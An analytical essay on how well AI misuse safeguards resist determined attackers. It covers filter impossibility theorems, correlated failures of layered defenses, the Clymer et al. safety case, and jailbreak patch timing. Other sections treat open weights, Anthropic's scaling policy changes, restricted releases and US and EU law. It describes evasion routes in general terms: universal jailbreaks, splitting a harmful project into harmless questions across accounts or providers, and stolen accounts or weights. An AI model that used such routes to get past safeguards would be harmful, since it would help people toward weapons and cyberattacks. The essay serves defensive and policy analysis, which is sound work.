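The last assumption is the weakest. Ball and colleagues admit that their model may seem contrived, but they point out that contrived flaws often become real ones. Their example is a weakness in Ethereum, a cryptocurrency platform, that seemed purely theoretical until an attacker used it in 2016 to steal more than $60 million. In the published version of the paper, *Computational Barriers to Filtering for AI Alignment* (2026), they also report that two small open filters missed 34% and 79% of 1,097 known jailbreak prompts. This shows that those filters were poor, but it isn't evidence for the theorem, since the prompts got through without any cryptography.

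The same researchers have a second theorem, about filters that check the model's answers. It holds even if the filter has more computing power than the model and also sees the question, so Anthropic's exchange classifier is not automatically exempt. But it assumes harm that neither the model nor the filter can measure, such as damage from a business plan that shows up only after someone carries out the plan. Instructions for a known weapon are easier to recognize, because experts can list what dangerous instructions would contain. The theorem is more worrying for novel weapons, for which nobody has such a list.

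*The Defense Trilemma* (2026) proves an impossibility result for one class of defenses against prompt injection, in which an attacker hides instructions in material that an AI system reads. The paper warns against concluding that defense is futile. Its theorems do not cover safety training, combinations of defenses or human review, which make up most of what a developer would use.

No theorem shows that a particular product must fail, but nobody has proved that one will withstand every determined attacker. The nearest thing to a guarantee is an option that Glukhov and colleagues describe, in which the model may accept and produce only text from a list approved in advance. The developer could in principle check every combination, but the restriction would remove most of what makes a language model useful.

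### Do three weak layers make a strong one?

Developers combine several safeguards because each one is imperfect. Suppose three layers each miss 10% of attacks. If their failures are independent, only 0.1% of attacks (0.1 × 0.1 × 0.1) get past all three. If they all miss the same attacks, the second and third layers add nothing and 10% still get through.

Even a small overlap in what the layers miss greatly increases the share of attacks that get past all of them. If 1% of attacks get past every layer for the same reason, and the layers' other failures are independent, then three layers that each miss 10% of attacks will together miss about 1.1%. That is roughly eleven times as many as if all their failures were independent. A company that measured each layer separately would not detect the overlap, because each layer misses 10% in both cases.

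*AI Alignment Strategies from a Risk Perspective* (2025) defends layering safety techniques because no single one is dependable enough alone. It also examines whether the techniques share failure modes, which matters more for resisting determined attackers than the number of techniques.

Experience with software is discouraging. *Builder, Defender, Breaker* (2026), a paper about using AI to write and test programs, recounts a classic experiment by Knight and Leveson in which programs written independently to the same specification failed on the same inputs far more often than would be expected by chance, because people with similar training make similar mistakes in the same difficult places. AI models also tend to make the same mistakes as one another. In a study of twelve models and 224 programming problems, Nogueira and colleagues found that combining five programs by majority vote improved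 reliability less than half as much as it would have if the programs had failed independently. Other research cited in *Builder, Defender, Breaker* found that models' errors become more alike as the models become more capable.

These are studies of programming errors, and jailbreaks may be different. Anthropic has some direct evidence about its own layers. Its probe and its separate classifier agreed with each other less than two separate classifiers did, which is a good reason to combine them. But Cunningham and colleagues trained the experimental probe on labels from another Constitutional Classifier, so the probe could have inherited that classifier's blind spots. If Anthropic's constitution leaves out a route to harm, every layer that learned from it may also miss that route.

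Layers are more likely to fail separately if they work in different ways. A customer identity check has little in common with a classifier, so a clever prompt won't get past both. But a stolen password might, if it belongs to a customer whom Anthropic has exempted from its classifiers.

An average as low as 0.1% also doesn't stop someone who can keep trying, and neither does xAI's limit of 1 in 20. If each attempt had an independent 0.1% chance of success, an attacker would have a 50% chance of getting through within about 700 attempts, which software can make in an afternoon.

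### The case for "slow, costly and short-lived"

The best reply is that misuse safeguards don't have to be perfect. If breaking them is slow and expensive enough, and has to be repeated every few days, most people who want to cause harm will give up or run out of money. Glukhov and colleagues themselves recommended treating the problem as one of computer security, where engineers routinely manage risks they can't eliminate.

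A company that relies on this reply has to show that its safeguards hinder attackers in this way. Google DeepMind's *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025) distinguishes two types of safety case. In an inability case, the developer argues that the model can't do the dangerous thing. Once the model can, the developer needs a case based on safeguards, which is harder to make.

Clymer, Weinbaum and colleagues (2025), in *An Example Safety Case for Safeguards Against Misuse*, worked through such a case for a hypothetical developer. It aims to show that the model does not raise the expected harm above a set threshold. In simplified form, the premises are:

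1. The only serious danger is that the model will help novices along one known route to large-scale harm. A novice here has little or no relevant experience and less than $30,000.
2. The red-teamers' list of forbidden requests represents what such a person would ask.
3. The safeguards in the test are no stronger than those protecting the public product.
4. The red-teamers are more skilled than the novices, have at least the same resources and want to win. They should be paid for success and own no shares in the company.
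5. The model behaves in the test as it will in use.
6. The developer's estimate of risk is pessimistic, both for today and for the following month if the safeguards suddenly stop working.
7. That estimate is below the threshold. If it starts to rise towards the threshold, the developer will repair the safeguards or restrict the model within a month.
8. The safeguards stay in place for as long as the model is available.

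If all eight premises are true, the conclusion follows. Premises 3 and 4 are largely under the developer's control, and an outsider could check them. Premises 2 and 6 are much harder to establish, and the example's only evidence for them is expert assessment. Premise 1 limits the argument to novices, so a company could not use it unchanged to cover the well-resourced teams that Anthropic has in mind at CB-2.

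Clymer and colleagues estimate the risk with a formula:

R = aD ∫ p(t) f(t) dt

The number of attempts per year is *a*, the damage from a successful attempt is *D*, and the chance of success for someone who spends time *t* on an attempt is *p(t)*. The function *f(t)* describes how long people are willing to spend. The developer calculates *R* with and without the model, and the difference is the harm the model adds. Safeguards reduce that harm by delaying each answer, so the same progress takes longer.

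Suppose, for illustration, that 20 people a year attempt a project that requires 100 answers from the model, and each can use two answers a day. Without safeguards, they need 50 days. Half of them persist that long, and one in ten of those who finish succeeds, so there is one success a year. Now suppose that getting around the safeguards adds 60 days, and only a tenth of the 20 persist for the full 110 days. Successes fall to one every five years.

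Every attacker in this example could beat the safeguards, but most give up first. The benefit depends entirely on how many give up between day 50 and day 110, and there is very little evidence about that. If three in ten kept going, there would be 0.6 successes a year. Clymer and colleagues call their formula a toy model with highly uncertain inputs, but still think it is better than no model. That seems right, if only because a company has to write down its guesses to use it.

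A developer can also use the formula to estimate how quickly it must react. In one simulation with example inputs, the risk crossed the threshold three months after a universal jailbreak appeared, so a one-month deadline for repairs would be soon enough. However, the simulation assumes that publishing a jailbreak doesn't change how many people attempt the project. A famous jailbreak could easily tempt people who would not otherwise have started.

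### Two days in every 37

Quick patches further increase the effort attackers need, as the earlier example of a 500-hour jailbreak showed. If a single attacker takes five weeks to find each jailbreak, and the developer patches each one two days after its first use, the attacker has access for 2 days out of every 37, or about 5% of the time.

If the attacker's project needs 60 days of the model's help, they will have to find 30 jailbreaks, which will take about three years. This is a strong argument for imperfect safeguards, because in this example they delay the attacker by years even though every jailbreak works completely.

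The result changes a great deal under less favorable assumptions:

| Situation | Share of the time with access |
|---|---|
| One attacker, every jailbreak patched after two days | 5% |
| Ten attackers search separately and share their jailbreaks | 43% |
| One attacker, but one jailbreak in ten goes unnoticed for 200 days | 38% |
| The attacker has a copy of the model | 100% |

The chance that at least one of the ten attackers has a working jailbreak on a given day is 1 − (35/37)^10. This assumes that they all find different jailbreaks and that patching one doesn't fix another. In practice, a patch would often block several similar jailbreaks, so the real chance might be lower.

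Clymer and colleagues account for attackers sharing jailbreaks. Their hypothetical developer keeps testing after release and lets its red team search social media and black markets for jailbreaks, as a criminal would. The developer also buys jailbreaks when the price falls to what a novice might conceivably pay. This should catch jailbreaks that strangers sell or post, but not those that a small group shares privately.

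Undetected jailbreaks weaken the argument further. In the third row of the table, the developer notices nine out of ten jailbreaks immediately and patches them in two days. The tenth stays open for 200 days, which raises the average to about 22 days. Halving the repair time to one day would reduce the attacker's access only from 38% to 37%, because nearly all the exposure comes from the jailbreak that nobody noticed. The patching speed a company advertises covers only the jailbreaks it knows about.

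The share of time with access is the wrong measure for attackers who need help only once, because they can wait five weeks, get their answer and keep it. This is a particular problem in cybersecurity, where code that exploits a software flaw keeps working until someone fixes the software, regardless of any change to the classifier. Clymer and colleagues admit that their safety case is difficult to make when a few requests are enough to cause serious harm. They leave threats that develop too quickly for a repair as an open problem.

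Biological weapons fit the argument better, but not perfectly. Clymer and colleagues assume that a novice makes a fixed number of requests a day and gains nothing from making more. This assumption is plausible for someone who has to run an experiment and see it fail before asking why, but less so for someone who can ask everything in the first two days.

### Harmful projects made of harmless questions

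An attacker can also divide a harmful project into questions that look harmless and ask them in separate conversations. No single answer breaks a rule, so even a classifier that judged every exchange correctly would let all of them through.

Glukhov and colleagues argue that no filter can solve this problem if it sees only one conversation at a time. The information that would reveal the project is in the user's head or in other conversations. Blocking the individual questions would also block a lot of ordinary science and programming. Fable 5 did roughly this for biology when it first came out.

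To split a request into pieces, the user has to know which questions to ask and how the answers fit together. Glukhov and colleagues point out that the pieces may be useless to anyone who lacks that knowledge, and that people who have it may not learn much from them. Knowing how to divide the project is a large part of the expertise a beginner lacks. Splitting requests is therefore more useful to trained people, who could use a model to speed up work they already understand. It is a bigger threat to a safeguard aimed at expert teams than to one aimed at novices.

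Monitoring across conversations and accounts is the obvious countermeasure, and Anthropic keeps records partly for this reason. It works less well if the user has several accounts under different names, and it doesn't cover questions the user puts to another company's model. If a person takes a third of the project to each of three developers, none of them sees the whole project. The developers could compare records, but they would have to share a lot of information about customers who have done nothing wrong.

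### Models that anyone can run

The safeguards discussed so far work because users have to access the model through the developer. They don't restrain someone who has their own copy of the model's weights, which is why the last row of the table is 100%.

Theft of the weights would undermine the eighth premise of the safety case, that the safeguards stay in place. Clymer and colleagues support this premise partly by saying that no outsider seems likely to be both motivated and able to remove the safeguards. A thief with the weights would be such an outsider. A company that uses this argument therefore has to defend its computer security as well as its classifiers.

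Developers of open models publish the weights, so attackers don't need to steal them. Epoch AI, a research organization that tracks AI progress, estimated in May 2026 that open models trailed the best closed ones by about four months. If dangerous abilities follow the same pattern, even perfect safeguards on a closed model would keep those abilities from the public for only about four months, after which an attacker could download an open model that has them.

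An open model could match a closed one at programming and general knowledge but still be worse at guiding a beginner through laboratory work. Its developer could also try to keep dangerous knowledge out of the model, so that removing its refusals would expose nothing dangerous. Clymer and colleagues describe two ways to do this. A developer can remove dangerous material from the training data, though nobody knows how well that would work. It can also try to remove the knowledge from a finished model, but researchers have shown that current methods are fragile and that people can get around them.

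Even a four-month lag between closed and open models is useful. Software companies can use the closed model to find and fix flaws before attackers have an equally good one, although four months is much too short to prepare most countries for a new pathogen. The lag also affects how much robustness is worth pursuing. If an equally capable model without safeguards will appear in four months, a safeguard that would take an attacker three months to break offers most of the available protection, and one that would hold for ten years adds only one month. This would change if open models fell further behind, or if their developers stopped publishing the most dangerous ones.

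## What happens when a developer cannot show that its safeguards hold?

Under the first two versions of its policy, Anthropic would have had to withdraw the model or pause training. Since February 2026 it has promised to maintain its existing protections and publish its reasoning, but it must delay a model only in situations that depend on its competitors. In practice, developers that doubt their safeguards have often limited their most dangerous models to selected customers. American state laws mostly hold a developer to a policy it writes itself, while the European Union's rules come closest to requiring safeguards that work.

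Suppose testers find a universal jailbreak for a model that could guide a beginner through making a biological weapon. The developer spends a month trying to fix it and fails, while a competitor is selling an equally capable model that is even easier to jailbreak. The developer's obligations at that point depend on which promises and laws apply.

### The original promise to stop

According to GovAI, Anthropic used to describe its policy as a commitment "not to train or deploy models capable of causing catastrophic harm" without adequate protection.

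Version 2.2 of Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy set out what the company would do if a model's safeguards fell short. It could first try a quick substitute that gave the same level of assurance, such as blocking some answers or sending questions on one subject to a weaker model. If no substitute was good enough, it would replace the model with one below the capability threshold. If the problem was security, it would delete the model's weights and pause training of any comparable model until the company's security was adequate.

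In the example, Anthropic could have kept selling the model by blocking almost every biology question, as it later did with Fable 5. If the jailbreak had also gotten past that block, Anthropic would have had to withdraw the model.

But both early versions had what GovAI calls an "escape clause". Version 1 allowed Anthropic to loosen its restrictions in an "extreme emergency", such as a clearly bad actor developing AI so recklessly that a global catastrophe was imminent. Version 2 broadened this exception, saying Anthropic might lower its safeguards if another developer had passed the same threshold, or was about to, without equivalent protection. Anthropic would then press the US government to act. The careless competitor in the example might have been enough to release Anthropic from its promise.

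The promise was therefore weaker than many people believed, and GovAI criticizes Anthropic for not correcting them. GovAI had already thought it unlikely that Anthropic would ever pause. The promise also gave the company a reason not to admit that a model had reached a higher threshold, because doing so could trigger very expensive safeguards or a pause.

### Public goals and Risk Reports

Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.0* (2026) dropped the general promise to stop. It added requirements that Anthropic publish a Frontier Safety Roadmap, with goals for improving its protections, and Risk Reports on the dangers that remain.

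The Roadmap's goals are not binding, but Anthropic reports publicly on whether it meets them and says it will try not to weaken a goal just because it can't reach it. How much this achieves depends on how demanding the goals are. One of the first was to launch ambitious research projects on security, which is much easier than finishing them. Anthropic had launched them by early April and has since set more detailed goals for the projects. Its goal of outperforming its bug bounty participants was more demanding, and it met that goal almost three months early.

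In a Risk Report, Anthropic has to estimate the risk that remains after its safeguards and explain whether the benefits of its models justify that risk. It has promised to acknowledge when a model poses a significant risk in absolute terms, even if other companies' models are just as dangerous. If it justifies going ahead partly by pointing to those other models, it must also describe how its competitors' models and safeguards compare with its own, and what it has done to encourage regulation.

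For the model with the unfixable jailbreak, Anthropic would have to explain the weakness and its reasons for continuing, but it might not have to do so for about seven months. Under the current version of its policy, a report can describe the situation as it stood up to 30 days before publication, and the next report may come six months later. A jailbreak found just after the first report's cutoff date could go unreported until the second. Anthropic must publish some analyses sooner when it has a much more capable model, but a failed safeguard does not trigger that requirement.

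External review is also limited, because reviewers can't stop a release. They must have relevant expertise and no financial interest in Anthropic, and the company asks them to publish their comments within 30 days. They see a nearly complete report and can say publicly that they disagree with its reasoning or that Anthropic has hidden too much.

Until recently, the requirement for external review did not apply to any of Anthropic's models. In November, the company announced that it had met the threshold for automating AI research, which should make review compulsory whenever a report is significantly redacted. METR's review that month shows that outsiders can usefully disagree with the company. Still, GovAI's complaint that Anthropic is "grading its own homework" remains fair for reports that don't trigger a review.

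### When Anthropic still promises to delay

Anthropic's remaining promises about delay are in an appendix on competitors. It describes three situations:

| Situation | What Anthropic must have evidence of | What it promises |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic is in the lead | It has a "highly capable" model, or soon will, and no competitor will have one soon | Delay until it can strongly argue that catastrophic risk is contained, or until it no longer has a significant lead |
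| Competitors have strong safety measures | Every competitor with such a model, now or soon, can make that strong argument | Match or exceed their overall protection, and delay until it can |
| One competitor has a better safeguard | The safeguard is a significant improvement, and Anthropic could adopt it at similar or lower cost | Make a significant effort to match it, without necessarily delaying |

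A "highly capable" model here is one that has crossed the threshold for automating AI research. The first two promises don't cover a model that is dangerous only because it could help someone make a biological weapon. The developer in the example could know that such a model's safeguards had failed and have no duty to delay under either promise.

Even for highly capable models, the conditions are hard to meet. In the first situation, Anthropic needs clear evidence that nobody else will soon catch up. Its chief executive has since written that leading US developers are "rarely more than a few months apart" (quoted in StanislavKrym, 2026, *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks*). If that is right, Anthropic will rarely have the clear lead that would oblige it to wait.

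The second situation does not hold if even one competitor is careless or secretive. Suppose each of five competitors has an independent 80% chance of giving Anthropic strong evidence that its own models are safe. The chance that all five do so is about 33%.

A close race in which at least one competitor has weak safeguards falls between these two situations. Anthropic has no duty to delay in that case, although it considers such a race likely. In April 2026, it added that it would "strongly consider" pausing in cases the appendix doesn't cover. This leaves the company free to pause, but outsiders can't accuse it of breaking a promise if it considers a pause and decides against one.

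### The argument against stopping alone

Anthropic defends these conditions with a collective-action argument, meaning that each developer acting alone can't solve a problem that they could solve together. Its steps are roughly these:

1. The danger to the public depends on what all the leading developers do.
2. If one developer pauses to improve its safeguards, others may carry on without strong ones.
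3. The developers with the weakest protections will then set the pace.
4. The developer that paused will fall behind and lose its ability to do safety research and benefit the public.
5. A pause by one careful developer could therefore make the world less safe.

Anthropic admitted in February that this situation had not yet arisen, but thought it likely enough to prepare for. It also argued that no company could meet some of the highest standards alone. It cited the research organization RAND, which judged that protecting a model's weights from the most capable state hackers is "currently not possible" and will probably require help from national security agencies.

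The argument works fairly well for the example, because an attacker who can jailbreak a competitor's equally capable model loses little if Anthropic withdraws its own. The attacker would lose a great deal if all the developers withdrew their models, but no single developer can make that happen. The argument is much weaker if only Anthropic's model could guide the beginner, because withdrawing it would remove the danger, at least for a while. Anthropic has promised to delay when it has a clear lead, which addresses this case, but only for highly capable models.

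One problem is that any developer can make the same argument. If five companies each believe they are more responsible than the others, each can conclude that its own pause would leave the field to less responsible companies, and none will pause. They can't all be right, and the public has no easy way to tell which one is.

Anthropic's strategy also depends on competitors copying its good behavior. *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026) calls this a "Race to the Top" and says that other companies often become more interested in a safety practice after losing job candidates to Anthropic because of it. If examples influence competitors this much, a pause might too. Anthropic could reply that a pause costs far more than most safety practices, and that a competitor can profit by ignoring it. That is a good reply, but it means the Race to the Top works least well for the most expensive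 measures.

GovAI thinks a pause could have been a credible signal that the risks were serious, and might have prompted others to act. A Risk Report in which Anthropic admits to an unacceptable risk but defends the release will attract much less attention. GovAI also worries that other companies will use Anthropic's change as an excuse to weaken their own promises.

On balance, though, GovAI came to prefer the new policy. It saw three options for Anthropic. The company could have paused when necessary and fallen behind. It could have kept the old promise and used the escape clause, which would have encouraged it to understate how much its own models added to the danger. Or it could drop the promise and admit why. GovAI preferred the third option, partly because Anthropic had not lowered any existing protections.

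This argument is persuasive if Anthropic would never have kept the old promise. But a company can make a promise unrealistic by refusing to keep it, and critics can reasonably object to treating that refusal as a reason to drop the promise.

In the same analysis, GovAI argued that if competition was the problem, Anthropic should push harder for regulation. The company has pushed harder for it since then. On 30 November 2026, Amodei proposed principles for federal legislation, and EconoTimes' *Anthropic Plans AI Development Pace Framework by Jan. 15, 2027* (2026) reports that the company is also preparing a policy framework on how fast AI development should go.

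Others reject the assumption that stopping is impractical. In *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”* (Lifland, 2026), the forecasting group AI Futures Project argues that companies should pause AI research as soon as possible to buy time and persuade China to negotiate. Amodei considers a pause "infeasible and undesirable" because authoritarian states might build powerful AI first and because he believes companies can build it safely. He adds that Anthropic would stop if it concluded that they could not. The blogger thezvi, in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, objects that Amodei never explains how Anthropic would find out it was wrong.

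### A delay nobody required

In the same essay, Amodei announced two delays. In the one closer to the example, Anthropic put off the general release of some models it had already trained until its systems for detecting and preventing misuse reached a higher standard, according to Business Today's *Anthropic delays next AI model training by six weeks*. Entrepreneur's *Anthropic CEO Says the Company Is Holding Back New AI Models* reports that the safeguards weren't strong enough.

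In the other delay, Anthropic moved the first stage of training for its next model from November to January so that it could improve the security of the model's weights and the model's own behavior. Anthropic said that the delay was not prompted by an incident and could last longer if the company was not satisfied by January (Johnson, 2026, *Anthropic announces six-week delay for latest frontier model to address security*). It was also moving more than 100 technical employees to safety and security work.

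The appendix on competitors did not clearly require either delay, so the delays are evidence that a company may hold back a model without a binding promise, even when its competitors are close behind. If a developer's lead is three months, a six-week delay uses up nearly half of it.

Outsiders can't check much of this. Tech Trenches' *Same Song, New Ticker* points out that nobody outside Anthropic saw the original schedule, and that Anthropic alone decides when its safeguards are good enough for training to resume. The company had also told potential investors about the training delay in October, before presenting it to the public as an example of pacing.

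The October disclosure makes the delay more believable, as the blog concedes, because a company risks legal trouble if it misleads investors. The disclosure doesn't show that the delay was long enough, or what standard the safeguards must meet before the withheld models go on general release. Anthropic has promised to explain its decisions in its Risk Reports, and the next one should be more informative if it states that standard.

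### Releasing the model to fewer people

A developer that can't make its safeguards withstand the whole public can give the model to fewer people. It then needs to know a few hundred customers well instead of stopping every anonymous attacker. Developers did this three times in 2026, in different ways:

| Date | Model | Selected users | General public |
|---|---|---|---|
| April | Claude Mythos Preview | Access for defensive security work | No access |
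| June | Claude Mythos 5 and Fable 5 | Mythos 5, with fewer safeguards | Fable 5, the same underlying model with strong safeguards |
| September | GPT-6 Astra | Most advanced cyber features | The model without those features |

Withholding Mythos Preview from the public protected against jailbreaks more fully than the June arrangement did, because the public can't jailbreak a model it can't reach. The June release still depended on robust safeguards. OpenAI restricted Astra after finding that it had reached the Critical level for cyberattacks, but that release also depended on robust safeguards unless the public can't reach the restricted features at all.

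Restricting a model can shrink a developer's lead over its competitors. According to Tech Trenches, Amodei wrote in October that Anthropic had held Mythos back from February to June and had probably given up "a significant chunk of a several-month model lead". Such a delay gives defenders time to fix software flaws, but it would help much less against a new pathogen.

Suppose one user in ten million wants to make a biological weapon. A public model with 100 million users would have ten such users. If the developer limited access to 10,000 users chosen at random, the expected number would be 0.001, and vetting should reduce it further. But if criminals stole one account in a thousand each year, they would get into about ten accounts with weaker safeguards. Most of the thieves would want money, not a weapon, but account security would then matter more than resistance to jailbreaks.

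The developer must also decide who counts as trustworthy. A large bank or software company can easily prove its identity and show that it has a security team. A volunteer who maintains widely used free software may not be able to, even though a flaw in that software could affect millions of people. Independent researchers, small hospitals and organizations in less favored countries may have the same difficulty. If these defenders are denied access, they have to protect themselves with weaker tools against attackers who can wait for another model.

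Independent safety testing suffers too if the developer excludes the testers. The UK's AI Security Institute, for example, did not get access to Mythos 5.1 before its release. A small group of customers will also include fewer people looking for unexpected weaknesses, although some of them may be better at finding them.

In the example, restricted release is probably the best response short of withdrawing the model. The developer could keep serving vetted vaccine researchers and give everyone else a weaker model for biology. The universal jailbreak would still exist, but few people who wanted to misuse the stronger model would be able to try.

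### What the law adds

California's Senate Bill 53, which took effect in January 2026, requires frontier model developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue to write, publish and follow a safety framework. The framework must explain how the developer identifies catastrophic capabilities, applies safeguards and reviews whether they are adequate before it releases a model. The state can seek up to $1 million in penalties for a violation.

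The law sets no standard for the safeguards themselves. A developer could be breaking the law if it leaves a jailbroken model on sale after promising to withdraw it, but if it promised only to publish a report, it could comply by publishing one. A developer may also weaken its framework, as long as it publishes the change and a justification within 30 days.

The law still adds to a voluntary policy by forbidding materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk, requiring developers to report serious incidents and protecting employees who raise concerns. But the legal duty may not cover everything in a responsible scaling policy. Anthropic wrote a separate Frontier Compliance Framework to meet its legal obligations, and thezvi takes this as proof that a company will write one document for the law and another "for real" if it has to.

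New York's RAISE Act, in force from 1 January 2027, takes much the same approach. It requires large developers to publish and follow a framework and to report safety incidents. An earlier version would have forbidden developers to deploy a model that created an unreasonable risk of critical harm. That rule would have applied directly to the jailbroken model, but New York dropped it from the final law.

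Illinois's Senate Bill 315 adds annual audits from 2028. These could expose a company that ignores its published policy, but they will do less about a company that follows a weak one, unless the auditors also test whether its safeguards stop skilled attackers.

The European Union's AI Act requires developers of general-purpose models with "systemic risk", roughly the most powerful models, to assess and mitigate that risk and carry out adversarial testing. The European Commission has been able to enforce these duties since 2 August 2026. It can fine a developer up to 3% of its worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher, and can tell the developer to add safeguards or take a model off the market.

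Developers can sign the code of practice to show that they comply with the Act. Signatories promise safeguards that are sufficiently robust under adversarial pressure, including jailbreaks, and agree not to proceed with a model unless its systemic risks are acceptable. In the example, publishing a frank report about the jailbreak would not be enough to meet these commitments. However, the developer writes its own criteria for acceptable risk, and the code doesn't specify how many hours of attack a safeguard must survive. A European regulator could challenge the developer's judgment, but it would have no simple test to apply.

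Amodei wants American law to go further than the state laws do. Mynavi News' *Anthropic、次期AIモデルの事前学習を6週間以上延期 CEOが規制の5原則を提唱* (2026) lists his five principles:

- Developers would have to assess risks when they start training a new frontier model or using it internally, as well as before its release. They would also have to disclose serious incidents.
- Government agencies or approved third parties would test and audit models, and the authorities could block the training, internal use or release of any that posed an unacceptable risk.
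- Independent evaluators would get access similar to an employee's.
- Developers would have to wait about 60 to 90 days before using a much more capable model to improve the next generation.
- The authorities could stop the training or deployment of a model that did not meet safety and security standards suited to its abilities.

Federal law would set a minimum that states could exceed, and a company that complied could still be liable for harm it caused through carelessness.

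Under the last principle, a regulator could stop both the developer in the example and its competitor from selling their models. This is the strongest answer to the collective-action argument, because neither company would be at a disadvantage to the other for protecting the public. The principle would not cover developers in countries without such a law, which is one reason Amodei also wants the United States to cooperate with China on AI safety.

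thezvi supports mandatory reports and audits but doubts that they will have "teeth". He thinks that a company could satisfy a reporting rule without taking it seriously, and asks who would audit the reports and decide whether they were good enough. The regulator would also have to decide how robust is robust enough. If the law required only a "strong argument", the regulator could end up accepting whatever the best-paid experts wrote. Lawmakers could instead specify the attackers a safeguard must resist, the minimum testing effort and the longest time a known jailbreak may stay open, then revise those numbers as attacks improve.
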